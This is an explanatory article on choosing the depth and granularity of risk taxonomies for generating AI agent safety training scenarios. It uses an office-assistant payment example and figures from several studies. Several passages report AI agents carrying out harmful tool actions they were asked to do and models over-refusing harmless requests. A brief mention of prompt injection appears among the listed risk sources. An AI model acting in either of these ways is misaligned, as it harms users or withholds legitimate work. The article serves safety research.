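# How Deep and How Fine a Risk Taxonomy Should Be When Generating Safety Training Scenarios for AI Agents

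## Risk taxonomies and the scenarios generated from them

A risk taxonomy is a tree of the ways something can cause harm or fail, with a few broad categories at the top and narrower ones below. Developers of AI agents use these trees to produce training material. A language model writes situations in which each of the narrowest categories of harm could occur, and the developers train an agent on examples of handling those situations well. Someone must first decide how finely to divide the tree. For example, "financial harm" could be one category or forty. If it stays one category, the situations may be very similar. Dividing it finely leaves few examples in each category, makes neighbouring categories harder to tell apart, and makes labelling take longer.

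### Agents with tools, and how they get safety training

An AI agent is roughly a language model connected to tools, though the term has no standard definition (*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, 2026). At each step, the model either calls a tool (such as a search engine, a mail account or a command line) or writes a reply. Software adds the tool's output to the model's input, and the model uses it to choose its next step. A user usually sets the goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with much less human oversight or help than a chatbot gets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

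An office assistant of this kind might read a small company's email, keep the calendar, file invoices and make payments. Real products are close to this. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI's Dots each have their own cloud computer and browser, work across Slack and Microsoft Teams, and ask for approval before sensitive actions. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) explains that ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay merchants, though a person still has to approve every purchase.

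A model's failures do more harm when it has tools, because an agent that goes along with a fraudster can send the email and move the money, where a chatbot would only produce text. Caution learnt in conversation also carries over badly to tool use. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both long since superseded, refused around 90% or more of harmful requests for information, but fewer than 20% of harmful requests that called for action with tools.

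Developers try to close that gap in post-training, the stage after a model has learnt from a huge body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good conduct. In reinforcement learning, it acts, and the training process rewards or penalises the result. Both methods need scenarios, which are tasks, with their tools and surroundings, written to test or train how an agent handles a risk. *JANUS* (2026), a method for generating scenarios, divides each one into four parts: the user's instruction, the available tools, a criterion for judging the agent's actions and, where the danger comes from outside, a plan for planting it in the environment. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run through a scenario, with every message, tool call and result.

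Collecting scenarios from real life has two drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues judge human annotation too expensive at the scale that training needs. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* that a developer who relies on real data can harden a model against a rare failure only after it has happened to someone. A list of risks helps, they explain, because sampling from a language model without a plan tends to produce clusters of typical cases and miss unusual ones. For example, if a model is asked for a thousand scenarios in which an office assistant causes harm, a great many will probably involve a phishing email.

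A risk taxonomy can still be based on real events. *EMBGuard* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, derives seven risk categories from injury records and safety guidelines and defines 24 patterns of how the accidents happen. Experts wrote the first scenarios for each pattern, and a language model wrote variants.

### From a category to a training example

Zhang and colleagues divided eight risk categories into 64 subcategories, then generated scenarios from the subcategories without dividing them further. "Online fraud", for example, has nine subcategories, including phishing, money laundering and wire fraud.

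The name of a leaf category gives a generating model little to work with, so a builder can attach a description. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes financial harm as including direct and indirect monetary loss, unauthorised transactions and economically damaging decisions. Zhang and colleagues attached sequences of actions. For each harm, a language model proposed sequences of one to five actions that would contribute to it, using 42 abilities such as web search, sending email and creating a payment. The researchers discarded the illogical sequences and kept 240.

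The generating model then receives a prompt containing the category, a sequence of actions and a set of concrete tools, and writes an instruction that a malicious user might give. Each action can use any of several interchangeable tools (four search engines for a web search, for example), so a sequence of N steps with M tools per step has M^N versions. Three steps with four tools each give 64 versions, which have the same plot and differ only in the tools used.

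To filter the instructions, a language model checks whether each one is as harmful or harmless as the researchers intended. A second model, which hardly ever refuses, tries to carry it out, which exposes missing details. The harmless instructions are meant to prevent over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues generated them from the same action sequences, without the malicious reading, and added borderline cases such as legitimate security testing. One model then carried out the harmless tasks in a simulated environment to produce trajectories, while a more cautious model wrote refusals for the harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on data from the finished set of 18,749 examples.

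AgentDoG scripted more of each trajectory in advance. It drew one leaf from each of three taxonomies, covering where the risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm follows, and decided whether the agent would catch the problem. A planning model wrote the task, chose the tools and fixed the step at which the risk enters. Other models wrote the user's messages, the agent's replies and the tools' output. The leaves also served as labels, so each finished trajectory was checked for whether it matched them and was otherwise sound. About 52% passed, so on average a leaf needs nearly two written trajectories for every usable one.

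Zhang and colleagues trained the agent itself, while the AgentDoG team trained a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a prompt, answer or trajectory is safe. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory as AgentDoG, did both. Its guard model filtered 32,787 pairs of generated trajectories down to 28,705 safe trajectories, and the researchers fine-tuned a small agent model on these and 50,000 ordinary examples of tool use. The agent's harm score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks, fell from 57% to 20%. Its success on ordinary tasks in another benchmark, AgentDyn, fell from 49% to 6%, although training on the ordinary examples alone halved it. All the training runs with safety data used the same taxonomy, so these figures are not evidence of how fine its leaves should be.

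### Depth is not the same as fineness

The depth of a leaf is the number of levels from the root down to it. Granularity is how narrow the leaves are, and it depends on depth and on how many children each category has. If every category has b children and the tree is d levels deep, there are b^d leaves. The same 64 leaves can therefore belong to a tree with one level and 64 children per category, two levels and eight children per category, three levels and four, or six levels and two.

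The number of levels alone doesn't describe a taxonomy well. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) sorts the risks of in-car assistants into four levels with 129 leaves, about twice as many as Zhang and colleagues' two-level taxonomy has.

The intermediate levels matter when a language model builds the taxonomy. Davidson and colleagues have a model propose children for each category, given its ancestors and siblings, and then criticise, merge and add to the proposals. Each round can miss a category. In their example, a tree of cat types that lacks the branch "big wild cats" also lacks every species under it, however carefully the model divides the other branches.

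Crossing taxonomies produces fine categories without adding depth. AgentDoG's three lists have 8, 14 and 10 leaves. Combining one leaf from each list gives 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, or cells, though not all of them are plausible.

Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories, at a given level, for which a dataset contains examples. Any coverage claim has to specify the level, because 100 scenarios spread over 200 leaf categories can cover at most half of them but may still cover every top-level category (Davidson and colleagues use the same numbers for combinations). Coverage also does not measure risks that the taxonomy omits.

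Sparsity means having too few examples per leaf or cell to train on or measure. A set of scenarios can be sparse even when it covers every leaf. Kumar and colleagues wrote one scenario and one prompt for each of their 129 leaves, so a model's refusal rate on any single leaf can only be 0% or 100%. They accept this limitation in order to isolate each failure, and suggest that others expand the prompts.

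Overlap is the extent to which one scenario fits two or more leaves equally well. Zhang and colleagues' tree includes "financial scam", "investment fraud" and "Ponzi scheme" among its nine kinds of online fraud, but a Ponzi scheme is an investment fraud, and an investment fraud is a financial scam. A scenario can fit several leaves even if each leaf lies on a single path from the root, because the path only fixes where the leaf sits in the tree. Kumar and colleagues therefore can't infer from the single paths, as they do, that their leaves are mutually exclusive.

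AgentDoG attributes overlap to lists that mix causes with consequences. It notes that many lists put prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), which is a source of risk, alongside unauthorised access, which is a consequence. Using three separate taxonomies fixes this problem, and *ATBench* (2026) has the same design, but categories within each taxonomy still overlap. If the accounting software returns a wrong total and the office assistant pays it without asking anyone, the error fits two of AgentDoG's own categories: "improper tool use", which includes trusting a tool's output unchecked, and "unconfirmed action", which includes spending money without consent.

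### The office assistant's financial harm, divided three times

Suppose "financial harm" is a leaf directly under the root. A first division might give four children: paying a fraudster, paying without the required approval, making an approved payment that is still wrong, and failing to pay on time. Wagman's example of an approved but wrong payment is an agent that stays within its spending authority but books a family's non-refundable holiday flights for the wrong weekend.

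The table traces the approval branch from broader to narrower categories. Approval rules are a realistic detail because Visa and OpenAI plan to let users set spending caps and approval requirements for agents that make payments, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

| Divisions | Leaf | A typical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | Financial harm | An unknown supplier emails a demand for £900, payable today. |
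| One | Payment without the required approval | The manager must approve anything above £500. The assistant, working through the month's invoices, finds one for £900 that nobody has approved. |
| Two | An approval that does not cover this payment | The manager approved a caterer's £900 bill last month. The caterer sends a new bill for £900, and the assistant finds the old approval in the mail. |
| Three | Amount changed after approval | The manager approved a caterer's £900 quote. The bill comes to £960 because two more guests came. The caterer wants the money by five o'clock and the manager is on a plane. |

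An agent can get the top scenario right by distrusting strangers. That habit doesn't help in the bottom one, where the caterer and the approval are genuine but the manager hasn't consented to the last £60. The narrow leaf also makes it easy to write the harmless counterpart, a bill for exactly £900, which the assistant should pay.

A capable generating model could have come up with the £960 bill from the words "financial harm" alone. Dividing the category makes such a scenario likely rather than just possible, but a developer might get the same effect by asking for variety in another way. Not every division adds a new decision. A fourth division, into increases below and above 10%, would mostly produce the same story with different numbers.

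### Three jobs for one tree

Developers use a taxonomy to instruct the generating model, to give labellers their categories, and to measure what a dataset covers. AgentDoG 1.5 uses one set of taxonomies for all three purposes. It samples leaf categories to start each trajectory, gives each unsafe trajectory in its benchmarks one primary label per taxonomy, and uses the same taxonomies to reduce common risks in the training data while keeping rare ones.

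Generation, labelling and counting need not use the same taxonomy depth. Overlapping categories do little harm in generation, where two nearly identical leaves produce some near-duplicate scenarios. They are a problem for labellers who must choose one category, because they lower inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which independent labellers give the same item the same category. Counting requires enough examples in each category for the counts to be meaningful, and categories that stay the same across datasets.

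AgentDoG 1.5 compromises by keeping its three top-level dimensions fixed, so that results remain comparable, while varying the leaves with the kind of agent. An agent that works with approvals gets a leaf for bypassing them, and a coding agent gets one for destructive changes to its workspace. In a tree, any scenario under "amount changed after approval" also belongs under "financial harm", but finding the narrower category from the broader one requires rereading the scenario. A team could therefore generate scenarios from the fourth level, have labellers assign second-level categories and report coverage for the first level.

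The question is whether dividing the taxonomy further makes the trained agent behave better and, if so, at what level each branch should stop (its stopping depth). An agent may behave no more safely even if its training data is more varied and a guard model detects more. A fair test needs a matched budget, meaning the number of training examples stays the same and only the taxonomy varies. It should also include a held-out category, a kind of harm that developers use only for testing, because no taxonomy lists every harm. For the office assistant, a developer would train one copy on a thousand scenarios written from "financial harm" and another on a thousand written from the leaves three divisions down, then see which copy pays the £960.

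## What the arithmetic of categories and budgets predicts

If a tree has d levels and each category has b children, the tree has b^d leaves, and N scenarios spread evenly give each leaf N/b^d. Suppose every division of "financial harm" produces four children, as the first one did, and the developer has a budget for 1,000 scenarios.

| Divisions | Leaves | Scenarios per leaf | Margin of error on one leaf's failure rate |
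|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 250 | ±6 percentage points |
| Two | 16 | about 62 | ±12 percentage points |
| Three | 64 | about 16 | ±25 percentage points |

The last column gives the usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.25/n) for n scenarios, when the developer uses the scenarios as a test and the agent fails about half of them. If a leaf has 16 scenarios and the agent fails half of them, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%, so the developer could easily miss a real improvement on that leaf.

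A fourth division would give 256 leaves, and keeping 16 scenarios in each would take 4,096 scenarios. Financial harm is only one branch. A tree with eight top-level categories, each divided three times in the same way, has 512 leaves, so 1,000 scenarios would give each leaf about two. If quality checks then rejected about half of what the model writes, as AgentDoG's did, each leaf would keep about one.

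Published scenario sets vary widely in how many scenarios they have per category. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, has 960 generated scenarios in 16 subcategories, an average of 60 each. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits a budget of 500 test cases into 25 subcategories of 20. Kumar and colleagues have one scenario per leaf. All three sets are for testing, so they are weak evidence of how many examples training needs.

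*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many examples detection requires. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. For one concept, probes typically reached half of their eventual improvement after about 100 examples generated from a detailed prompt, but after only 38 when a one-sentence prompt described a single test set. The narrower target needed fewer examples, which suggests that narrow leaves of a taxonomy may too. But 64 leaves at 38 examples each would still take 2,432 examples if nothing learnt from one leaf helped with another. Training an agent to act safely may take more or fewer examples than training a probe.

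### Crossing taxonomies

Examples become sparse much faster when a developer crosses taxonomies. *ATBench* has 497 unsafe trajectories for the same 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 cells as AgentDoG, an average of 0.44 per cell. Even if every trajectory fell in a different cell, 623 cells would be empty.

Random placement does worse, because some trajectories land in cells that already have one. The chance that N random trajectories all miss a given cell out of K is (1 − 1/K)^N, or approximately e^(−N/K). Here that is e^(−0.44), so about 64% of the cells would be empty and the 497 trajectories would occupy only about 400 cells. This assumes every cell is equally likely. If some are more likely than others, the expected number of empty cells goes up.

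Some empty cells don't matter because they describe impossible combinations. A developer who decides that an office assistant cannot cause physical harm can strike out 8 × 14 = 112 cells at once. Davidson and colleagues have a model decide which taxonomies to sample together, and with what weights, so that a dataset of stories does not include combinations such as a horror novel for toddlers. Even if half of the 1,120 cells were impossible, 497 random trajectories would leave about 41% of the remaining cells empty.

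The counts are much higher when each list is taken separately, at about 62 trajectories per source of risk, 36 per type of failure and 50 per type of harm. Pairs of lists average between 3.6 and 6.2 trajectories per combination. A developer can therefore cross the lists and get variety within each one using relatively few trajectories, but would need far more to cover every three-way combination.

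### Random draws and quotas

To cover every leaf, a developer who picks one at random for each scenario needs far more scenarios than there are leaves. This is the coupon collector's problem. Once i of K equally likely leaves have appeared, the next draw is a new one with probability (K − i)/K, so the average wait for a new leaf is K/(K − i) draws. These waits add up to K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which is approximately K(ln K + 0.577).

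Covering all 64 leaves takes about 303 draws on average. The first 32 leaves take about 44 of those draws, and the last leaf takes 64 on average. Covering all 1,120 cells takes about 8,500 draws, 17 times the number of unsafe trajectories in ATBench.

With a quota, 64 scenarios are enough to reach 64 leaves. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a system that generates tests for comparing language models, divides N items among K combinations of attributes. It guarantees each combination at least N/K items, rounded down, and uses the remainder to balance the attributes individually. Under that rule, 1,000 scenarios are enough to give each of 64 leaves at least 15, with 40 left over. For 497 trajectories and 1,120 cells, however, N/K rounds down to zero, so the quota doesn't guarantee any cell a trajectory.

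A quota also controls only what the developer asks for. The generating model can write a scenario that belongs in a different category, so Apartsin and Aperstein's system reports how many items each combination actually received. Two annotators reviewed 160 scenarios from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* and flagged problems in 13, and a mismatch between the scenario and its risk label was among the most common.

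Two studies measured how much targeting helps, using features in place of leaves. Features are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can associate with a meaning. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a selected set of 1,200 safety examples covered 91.7% of the safety features, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. The researchers used features to select the examples, so the selected set was almost certain to cover more of them.

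*Qwen-Scope* (2026) generated safety examples aimed at particular features and covered 99.74% of those features, while the same number of untargeted examples left substantial gaps. It then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 4,000 real safety examples plus 4,000 synthetic ones. Accuracy on a safety test was 77.75% when the synthetic examples were targeted and 72% when they were untargeted. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, 20.5% instead of 36%. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with targeted examples, 24% of the time instead of 20%.

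### Repetition within a broad category

Leaving "financial harm" undivided would avoid sparsity, but the scenarios would then cluster around typical cases. Suppose financial harm contains 64 distinct plots, and 95% of what the model writes falls into four of them. Out of 1,000 scenarios, about 950 would repeat those four plots. If the other 50 were spread at random among the remaining 60 plots, about 26 plots would never appear. A second thousand scenarios would add another 950 repeats and only about 15 of the missing plots.

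Those percentages are invented, but Lingo and Chhajer (2026) measured the same pattern in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*. They asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions 200 times, starting a new conversation each time. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the duplication rate depends heavily on the subject, and we can't assume that 34% applies to safety scenarios. The measure could also understate the problem because it compares the overall meaning of two texts. Two phishing emails about different companies might count as different even though they teach the agent the same decision.

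Repeated scenarios make the N in N/K misleading. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that works as an effective number of samples. The score is 1 if all samples are identical and n if all n are distinct, and merging a dataset with an exact copy of itself doesn't change it. By that standard, 1,000 scenarios from a broad category might count as only a few hundred.

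Training models on human ratings is probably one cause of this repetition. Raters tend to prefer answers to which a model already assigns a high probability, so training on their ratings preserves a bias towards conventional answers, according to research that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews. The paper's own experiments show that repetition is not inevitable, since a fine-tuned model's output can even be more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

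Narrow requests seem to produce more varied output. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. Common forms and topics often produced repetitive poems, but for especially rare or unusual requests the variety approached that of human poets. A leaf such as "amount changed after approval" is an unusual request in this sense, so the study gives a good reason to expect finer leaves to produce more varied scenarios, though poems have no tools or consequences. For agents, Chen and colleagues similarly argue that simply prompting a model for test cases tends to yield the obvious failures and leave rare ones untested.

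A developer can also reduce duplication without dividing the category. Lingo and Chhajer gave the model a list of its recent ideas, told it which kinds were overrepresented, and rejected near-duplicates. That removed the measured duplication in all three subjects. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems, instead hides earlier scenarios from the generating model, on the grounds that a model that sees them will write minor variations on them. A separate critique step then enforces variety. A fair comparison of two taxonomies has to use the same method for both, or the finer one may get credit for variety that a better prompt would also have produced.

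Repetition can also return inside a narrow leaf if the developer asks for enough scenarios. Davidson and colleagues warn that scenario outlines written independently from the same combination of categories become more alike as their number grows. To counter this, they have the model write several outlines together and keep a sample. When they need many outlines per combination, they can show the model the earlier attempts instead.

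### Branches that the tree misses

Each level added to a taxonomy leaves out some risks, and no budget can recover them. Suppose each division captures 90% of what belongs under a category. Two divisions capture 0.9² = 81%, three capture 0.9³ = 73%, and four capture 66%. With three divisions, the developer can fill every leaf and report complete coverage of the tree even though more than a quarter of financial harm has no leaf.

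The office assistant's tree has such a gap. Its first division lists four ways to mishandle the company's outgoing payments, and none of them covers an assistant that forgets to bill a customer. The undivided category "financial harm" includes that scenario, although the generating model may rarely produce it.

The propose-and-criticise method of Davidson and colleagues reduces the loss, partly because it generates each category's subcategories several times and pools the results, and different attempts miss different things. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of including some category, three attempts would include it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that omits customer billing once will probably omit it again, so pooling finds fewer categories than this and the critic has to add some of the rest.

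For subjective subjects such as online harm, the resulting trees matched on average 78% of the categories in trees made by human experts, against 50% for a single request. For subjects with a more settled classification, such as minerals, they matched 74% against 52%. The experts' tree of online harmful content allows a rough check on the 90% assumption. It has two levels below the root, and the method matched 75% of its categories, against 59% for a single request. If both divisions lost the same share, each captured about 87% with the method and 77% without it. At those rates, three divisions would capture 65% with the method and 45% without it.

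These figures could be too pessimistic, because the generating model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now old and the model-written trees contained many sensible categories that the experts' trees lacked. But a model from the same family did the grading, and may have graded too leniently.

### A trade-off between bias and variance

Statisticians divide a model's error into bias, which more examples of the same kind would not remove, and variance, which comes from having a small sample. If most of the office assistant's thousand scenarios are about fraudsters, the problem is bias, because another thousand of the same kind will not teach it to question the caterer's extra £60. The problem is variance if it instead sees three scenarios about changed amounts and all three happen to involve caterers, because it may learn to be careful with caterers rather than with changed amounts.

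A simple model of the trade-off gives the error with K leaves and N scenarios as

error = A/K + sK/N

where A measures how much harm it does to lump unlike cases together and s how much the examples within a leaf vary. The first term falls as leaves get narrower, and the second rises as each leaf gets fewer examples. The error is lowest at K = √(AN/s). If this is right, a developer with four times the budget should use only twice as many leaves, and one more four-way division is worth making only when the budget is 16 times as large.

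The formula is only a rough guide. Bias may fall steeply for the first two divisions and then hardly at all, if further divisions add no new decisions. Missed branches add a bias that grows with depth. We also cannot find A or s by counting. Only training runs that vary the taxonomy with the same budget can show where the minimum lies, or whether there is a noticeable one.

Lingo and Chhajer report a result that looks like the variance side of the trade-off. They trained a text classifier on generated packaging ideas. With 760 training examples in 9 classes, its F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms) was 30.5%. With 328 examples in 22 classes, it was 14.2%. The average number of examples per class fell from 84 to 15. But the second classifier also had less data in total and a harder task, with more classes to choose from, so the comparison does not isolate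 the effect of finer categories.

The calculations also rest on three assumptions about the leaves. One is that all leaves are equally likely, varied and hard to learn. In reality, 16 scenarios may cover every variation of "the same bill paid twice" but only a small part of "paying a fraudster". Experiments on generated data can test this by measuring how soon the scenarios for each leaf start to repeat, and the counts that dataset builders publish show whether they treat leaves equally.

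Another assumption is that leaves do not overlap. *CircuitSynth* (2026) criticises TreeSynth, an earlier method that divides a subject into a tree and samples from its leaves, for its poor handling of items that belong in several categories. If each of the 64 leaves exactly duplicated one other, there would be only 32 distinct leaves, with about 31 scenarios each. The data would be less sparse, but also less varied, than with 64 distinct leaves. Annotation studies are relevant here because overlap lowers agreement between labellers.

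The most important assumption is that a scenario teaches the agent only about its own leaf. If practice with changed amounts also helps with approvals meant for a different supplier, 16 scenarios per leaf teach more than the table implies. Experiments that train on some kinds of harm and test on held-out ones measure this transfer directly. In the extreme case, all 64 leaves might teach one lesson, such as checking that an approval covers the specific payment being made. The agent would then have 1,000 examples of that lesson however finely the developer had divided the tree, and having few scenarios per leaf would be a problem for measurement but not for training.

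## Experiments on generated data: do finer categories give more varied and harder scenarios?

A developer can test directly whether finer categories help by writing one set of prompts from each level of the same taxonomy and comparing the sets. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions for chatbots about medical advice and self-harm. Models failed a few percentage points more often on questions written from three levels than on questions written from two.

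### Two levels against three

A language model proposed the first two levels of each NodeSyn taxonomy, and experts corrected them. The third level is three keywords for each second-level topic. For example, the topic "germs" in dehumanising hate speech has the keywords "vermin", "disease" and "filth". Experts disagreed too much about terms this narrow to write them by hand for every new subject, so the researchers fine-tuned a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to produce them. In a blind review of taxonomies about education and culture, the tuned model scored 88% for accuracy, against 60% for the same model without tuning.

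NodeSyn then searches for published research on each topic and extracts the occupations, demographic groups and countries it mentions. A language model writes questions from the categories, the keywords and these details. The researchers put the questions to four leading models, labelled A to D, and had another model rate the answers. A medical answer failed if it contained no warning that the model is not a medical professional. A self-harm answer failed if the rater judged it harmful or risky, for instance because it described methods in too much detail or left out sources of help.

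The table gives the failure rates in per cent. The "generic" questions came from a single prompt without a taxonomy.

| Subject | Model | Generic | Two levels | Three levels | Gain from third level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 9.00 | 23.56 | 26.74 | 3.18 |
| | B | 5.10 | 26.15 | 32.29 | 6.14 |
| | C | 6.90 | 26.72 | 31.25 | 4.53 |
| | D | 5.10 | 22.99 | 28.82 | 5.83 |
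| | Average | 6.53 | 24.86 | 29.78 | 4.92 |
| Self-harm | A | 14.00 | 22.60 | 25.49 | 2.89 |
| | B | 2.00 | 15.38 | 15.88 | 0.50 |
| | C | 2.25 | 7.45 | 9.89 | 2.44 |
| | D | 2.00 | 9.62 | 14.62 | 5.00 |
| | Average | 5.06 | 13.76 | 16.47 | 2.71 |

The third level raised the failure rate in all eight comparisons. Using a one-tailed test, which can detect only a rise, Rashid and colleagues report p-values of 0.0027 for medical advice and 0.0076 for self-harm. Doubling these for a two-tailed test gives about 0.005 and 0.015, so the choice of test makes little difference.

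A more serious problem is that the test treats every answer as a separate observation, although all four models answered the same questions. If the models had failed on exactly the same questions, there would be a quarter as many independent observations, and the one-tailed p-values would be about 0.08 and 0.11. The models' failure rates differ, so they can't all have failed on the same questions, but the evidence is still weaker than the published p-values suggest.

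The figures for single models are even weaker. The percentages imply 348 medical questions at two levels and 288 at three, and 416 self-harm questions at two levels and 718 at three. With samples of this size, only Model D's rise on self-harm would be statistically significant by itself. Model B's half-point change could easily be due to chance.

Human reviewers also found that the automated rater had made errors in 60 of 700 sampled cases, or 8.6%, which is more than either average gain. Errors that affect both sets of questions equally would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. But if the rater was worse at judging answers to very specific questions, its errors could distort the comparison.

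Even if the gain is real, the narrower categories may not have caused it. The tuned generator's training data included 327 examples about health or medical advice and 127 about self-harm or suicide, the two subjects of the test, so a team that asks a model without this tuning for a third level may gain less. Three more keywords also make any prompt more specific, so a useful control would have added three details of another kind, such as a place, a deadline and a family relationship, to the two-level prompts.

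The extra medical failures also may not be more dangerous. "Malpractice liability" was among the topics that contributed most of them. A model fails the test if it discusses liability with a doctor without mentioning that it isn't a medical professional, though this poses little risk to anyone. But a model that recommends a specific dose passes if it adds a disclaimer.

The third level accounts for about a fifth of the total rise in failures over generic questions in medical advice, and a quarter in self-harm. This pattern could reflect diminishing returns, but the generic questions also lacked the details from published research, and the prompt for the medical ones asked for jailbreak tactics, which the target models may have recognised. The comparison between two levels and three is cleaner, but it covers only one step, so it doesn't show what a fourth level would do.

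Rashid and colleagues also tested guard models on the three-level questions. One guard model classed 56% of them as safe, compared with 14% of human-written questions. The researchers didn't report the same figure for two-level questions, so this result isn't evidence about taxonomy depth.

The experiment gives agent developers a modest reason to expect harder test scenarios from adding a well-made level to the taxonomy, though it involved no tools or training. Agents probably learn little from scenarios they already handle well, so a higher failure rate is a good sign for training data. But a scenario can also be hard because it is confusing or because the rubric fits it badly.

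### How TreeSynth divides a subject

NodeSyn measured difficulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TreeSynth*, measured variety, using trees with thousands of leaves, and then trained models on the data. Their method starts from a written description of the data, such as "school maths word problems", and builds the tree as follows:

1. A language model writes a small set of examples that are as different from one another as possible (the "pivot" examples).
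2. Another model chooses the one dimension that best separates them, and sorts each example under exactly one value. For school maths, this might be the type of operation, with addition and subtraction as values.
3. A model adds values that the examples missed, such as square root and modulus.
4. Each value becomes a child category, and the process repeats inside it. Under addition, the next dimension is the kind of object (fruit, animals, money, cookies). Under cookies, it is what finally happens to them (someone eats, shares or buys them).
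5. Division stops at a maximum depth. The generating model then writes problems for each leaf, with all the values on the path from the root in its prompt.

Some dimensions, such as the numbers in a maths problem, have endless possible values. If a dimension has more values than a set limit, TreeSynth creates a single open-ended child and draws a value at random whenever it needs one. An earlier version of the paper gives the settings as ten pivot examples, a limit of ten values per dimension, ten problems per leaf, and a maximum depth of four for maths and code and three for a psychology task.

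The second step would need care in safety work, because the dimension that best separates a set of examples may not change the right answer. For instance, a math problem about cookies can require the same addition as one about fruit. Similarly, ten scenarios about an office assistant's payments might differ most visibly in the type of supplier. The tree would then have branches for caterers, printers and couriers, when the developer wanted branches for missing, expired and insufficient approvals. TreeSynth's prompt doesn't ask for the dimension that most changes what the agent should do, but a different prompt could.

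Wang, Chen and colleagues measured variety with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average similarity between texts, so a lower score means more variety. With GPT-4o as the generator, TreeSynth scored 0.12 on competition maths, 0.19 on coding and 0.35 on school maths. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt scored 0.29, 0.32 and 0.45. Persona Hub, which gets variety from a large collection of imaginary people instead of a tree, tied with TreeSynth on school maths, but its texts were much less varied on the other two.

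The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on equal-sized samples from each dataset. Averaged over four maths and coding tests, TreeSynth's data beat human-written data by 7 to 12 percentage points and the best rival synthetic data by 2 to 6, depending on the models. The results have no error bars.

Variety explains these gains poorly. On competition maths, TreeSynth's GPT-4o data was far more varied than Persona Hub's (similarity scores of 0.12 and 0.28, where lower means more varied), but Qwen scored only 66.8% after training on TreeSynth's data and 66.2% after training on Persona Hub's. On one coding test, Qwen scored 80.5% whether it trained on data from TreeSynth, repeated sampling or a third method, Evol-Instruct, although their similarity scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. When a Llama model generated the school maths problems, Persona Hub's were very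 slightly more varied than TreeSynth's, yet Llama 3.1 8B scored 61% with Persona Hub's problems and 69% with TreeSynth's. The methods presumably differ in other ways that matter, such as the difficulty or clarity of their problems.

These experiments compare TreeSynth with other methods, not a shallow tree with a deep one. But they do show that training can work with very few problems per leaf. At ten problems per leaf, a set of 100,000 problems implies about 10,000 leaves. The samples for the equal-size maths comparisons had about 7,500 problems, so the average leaf supplied less than one. The models still learnt more from them than from the human-written sets. Having so few problems per leaf is harmless here because skills transfer between leaves, so a model that learns to add up cookies also learns to add up apples. A developer could use so few safety scenarios per leaf only if their lessons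 transferred in the same way.

TreeSynth can also sort an existing dataset into its leaves, delete examples from crowded ones and write new examples for thin ones. This rebalancing improved Llama's accuracy on SimpleToM, which tests whether models can work out what the characters in a story know. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 86.8% when the original data came from repeated sampling, and from 85.7% to 88.6% when it came from Persona Hub. Data written entirely from the tree gave 88.0%. A developer who already has a thousand scenarios may therefore be able to use the tree to find and fill the gaps instead of starting again.

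### What the measures of variety miss

The scenario with the caterer's £960 bill and its harmless £900 counterpart have almost identical text, so an embedding model would probably give them nearly the same vectors, and a filter that removes near-duplicates could well delete one. That would hurt training, because the agent learns from the pair exactly where the boundary lies.

Scores of this kind also depend on the embedding model. Lingo and Chhajer tested a method called Dynamic Context Evolution. They scored each new idea by multiplying how unexpected the generating model estimated it to be by its distance from the nearest earlier idea, then calculated how much of the first batch's score the last batch retained. With an OpenAI embedding model, their method retained 28.5% and plain repeated prompting 27.0%. With a different embedding model on the same texts, plain prompting retained more,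 32.7% against 28.7%.

Counting clusters of similar texts is no more reliable. When a cluster had to contain at least five ideas, Dynamic Context Evolution produced 17.7 clusters on average and plain prompting 11.0. When the minimum was three, plain prompting produced more, 32.7 against 19.7, perhaps because its repetitive output broke up into many small groups. A developer who compares a coarse tree with a fine one should fix these settings in advance, because otherwise it will be easy to find a setting that favours the tree they prefer.

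Measuring coverage at each level of a taxonomy requires no embeddings, but the result depends on the taxonomy. If a developer writes scenarios from 64 leaves and then counts how many of those leaves the scenarios cover, coverage will be nearly complete whether or not the scenarios are any good. A fair comparison of two taxonomies would label both sets of scenarios with a third.

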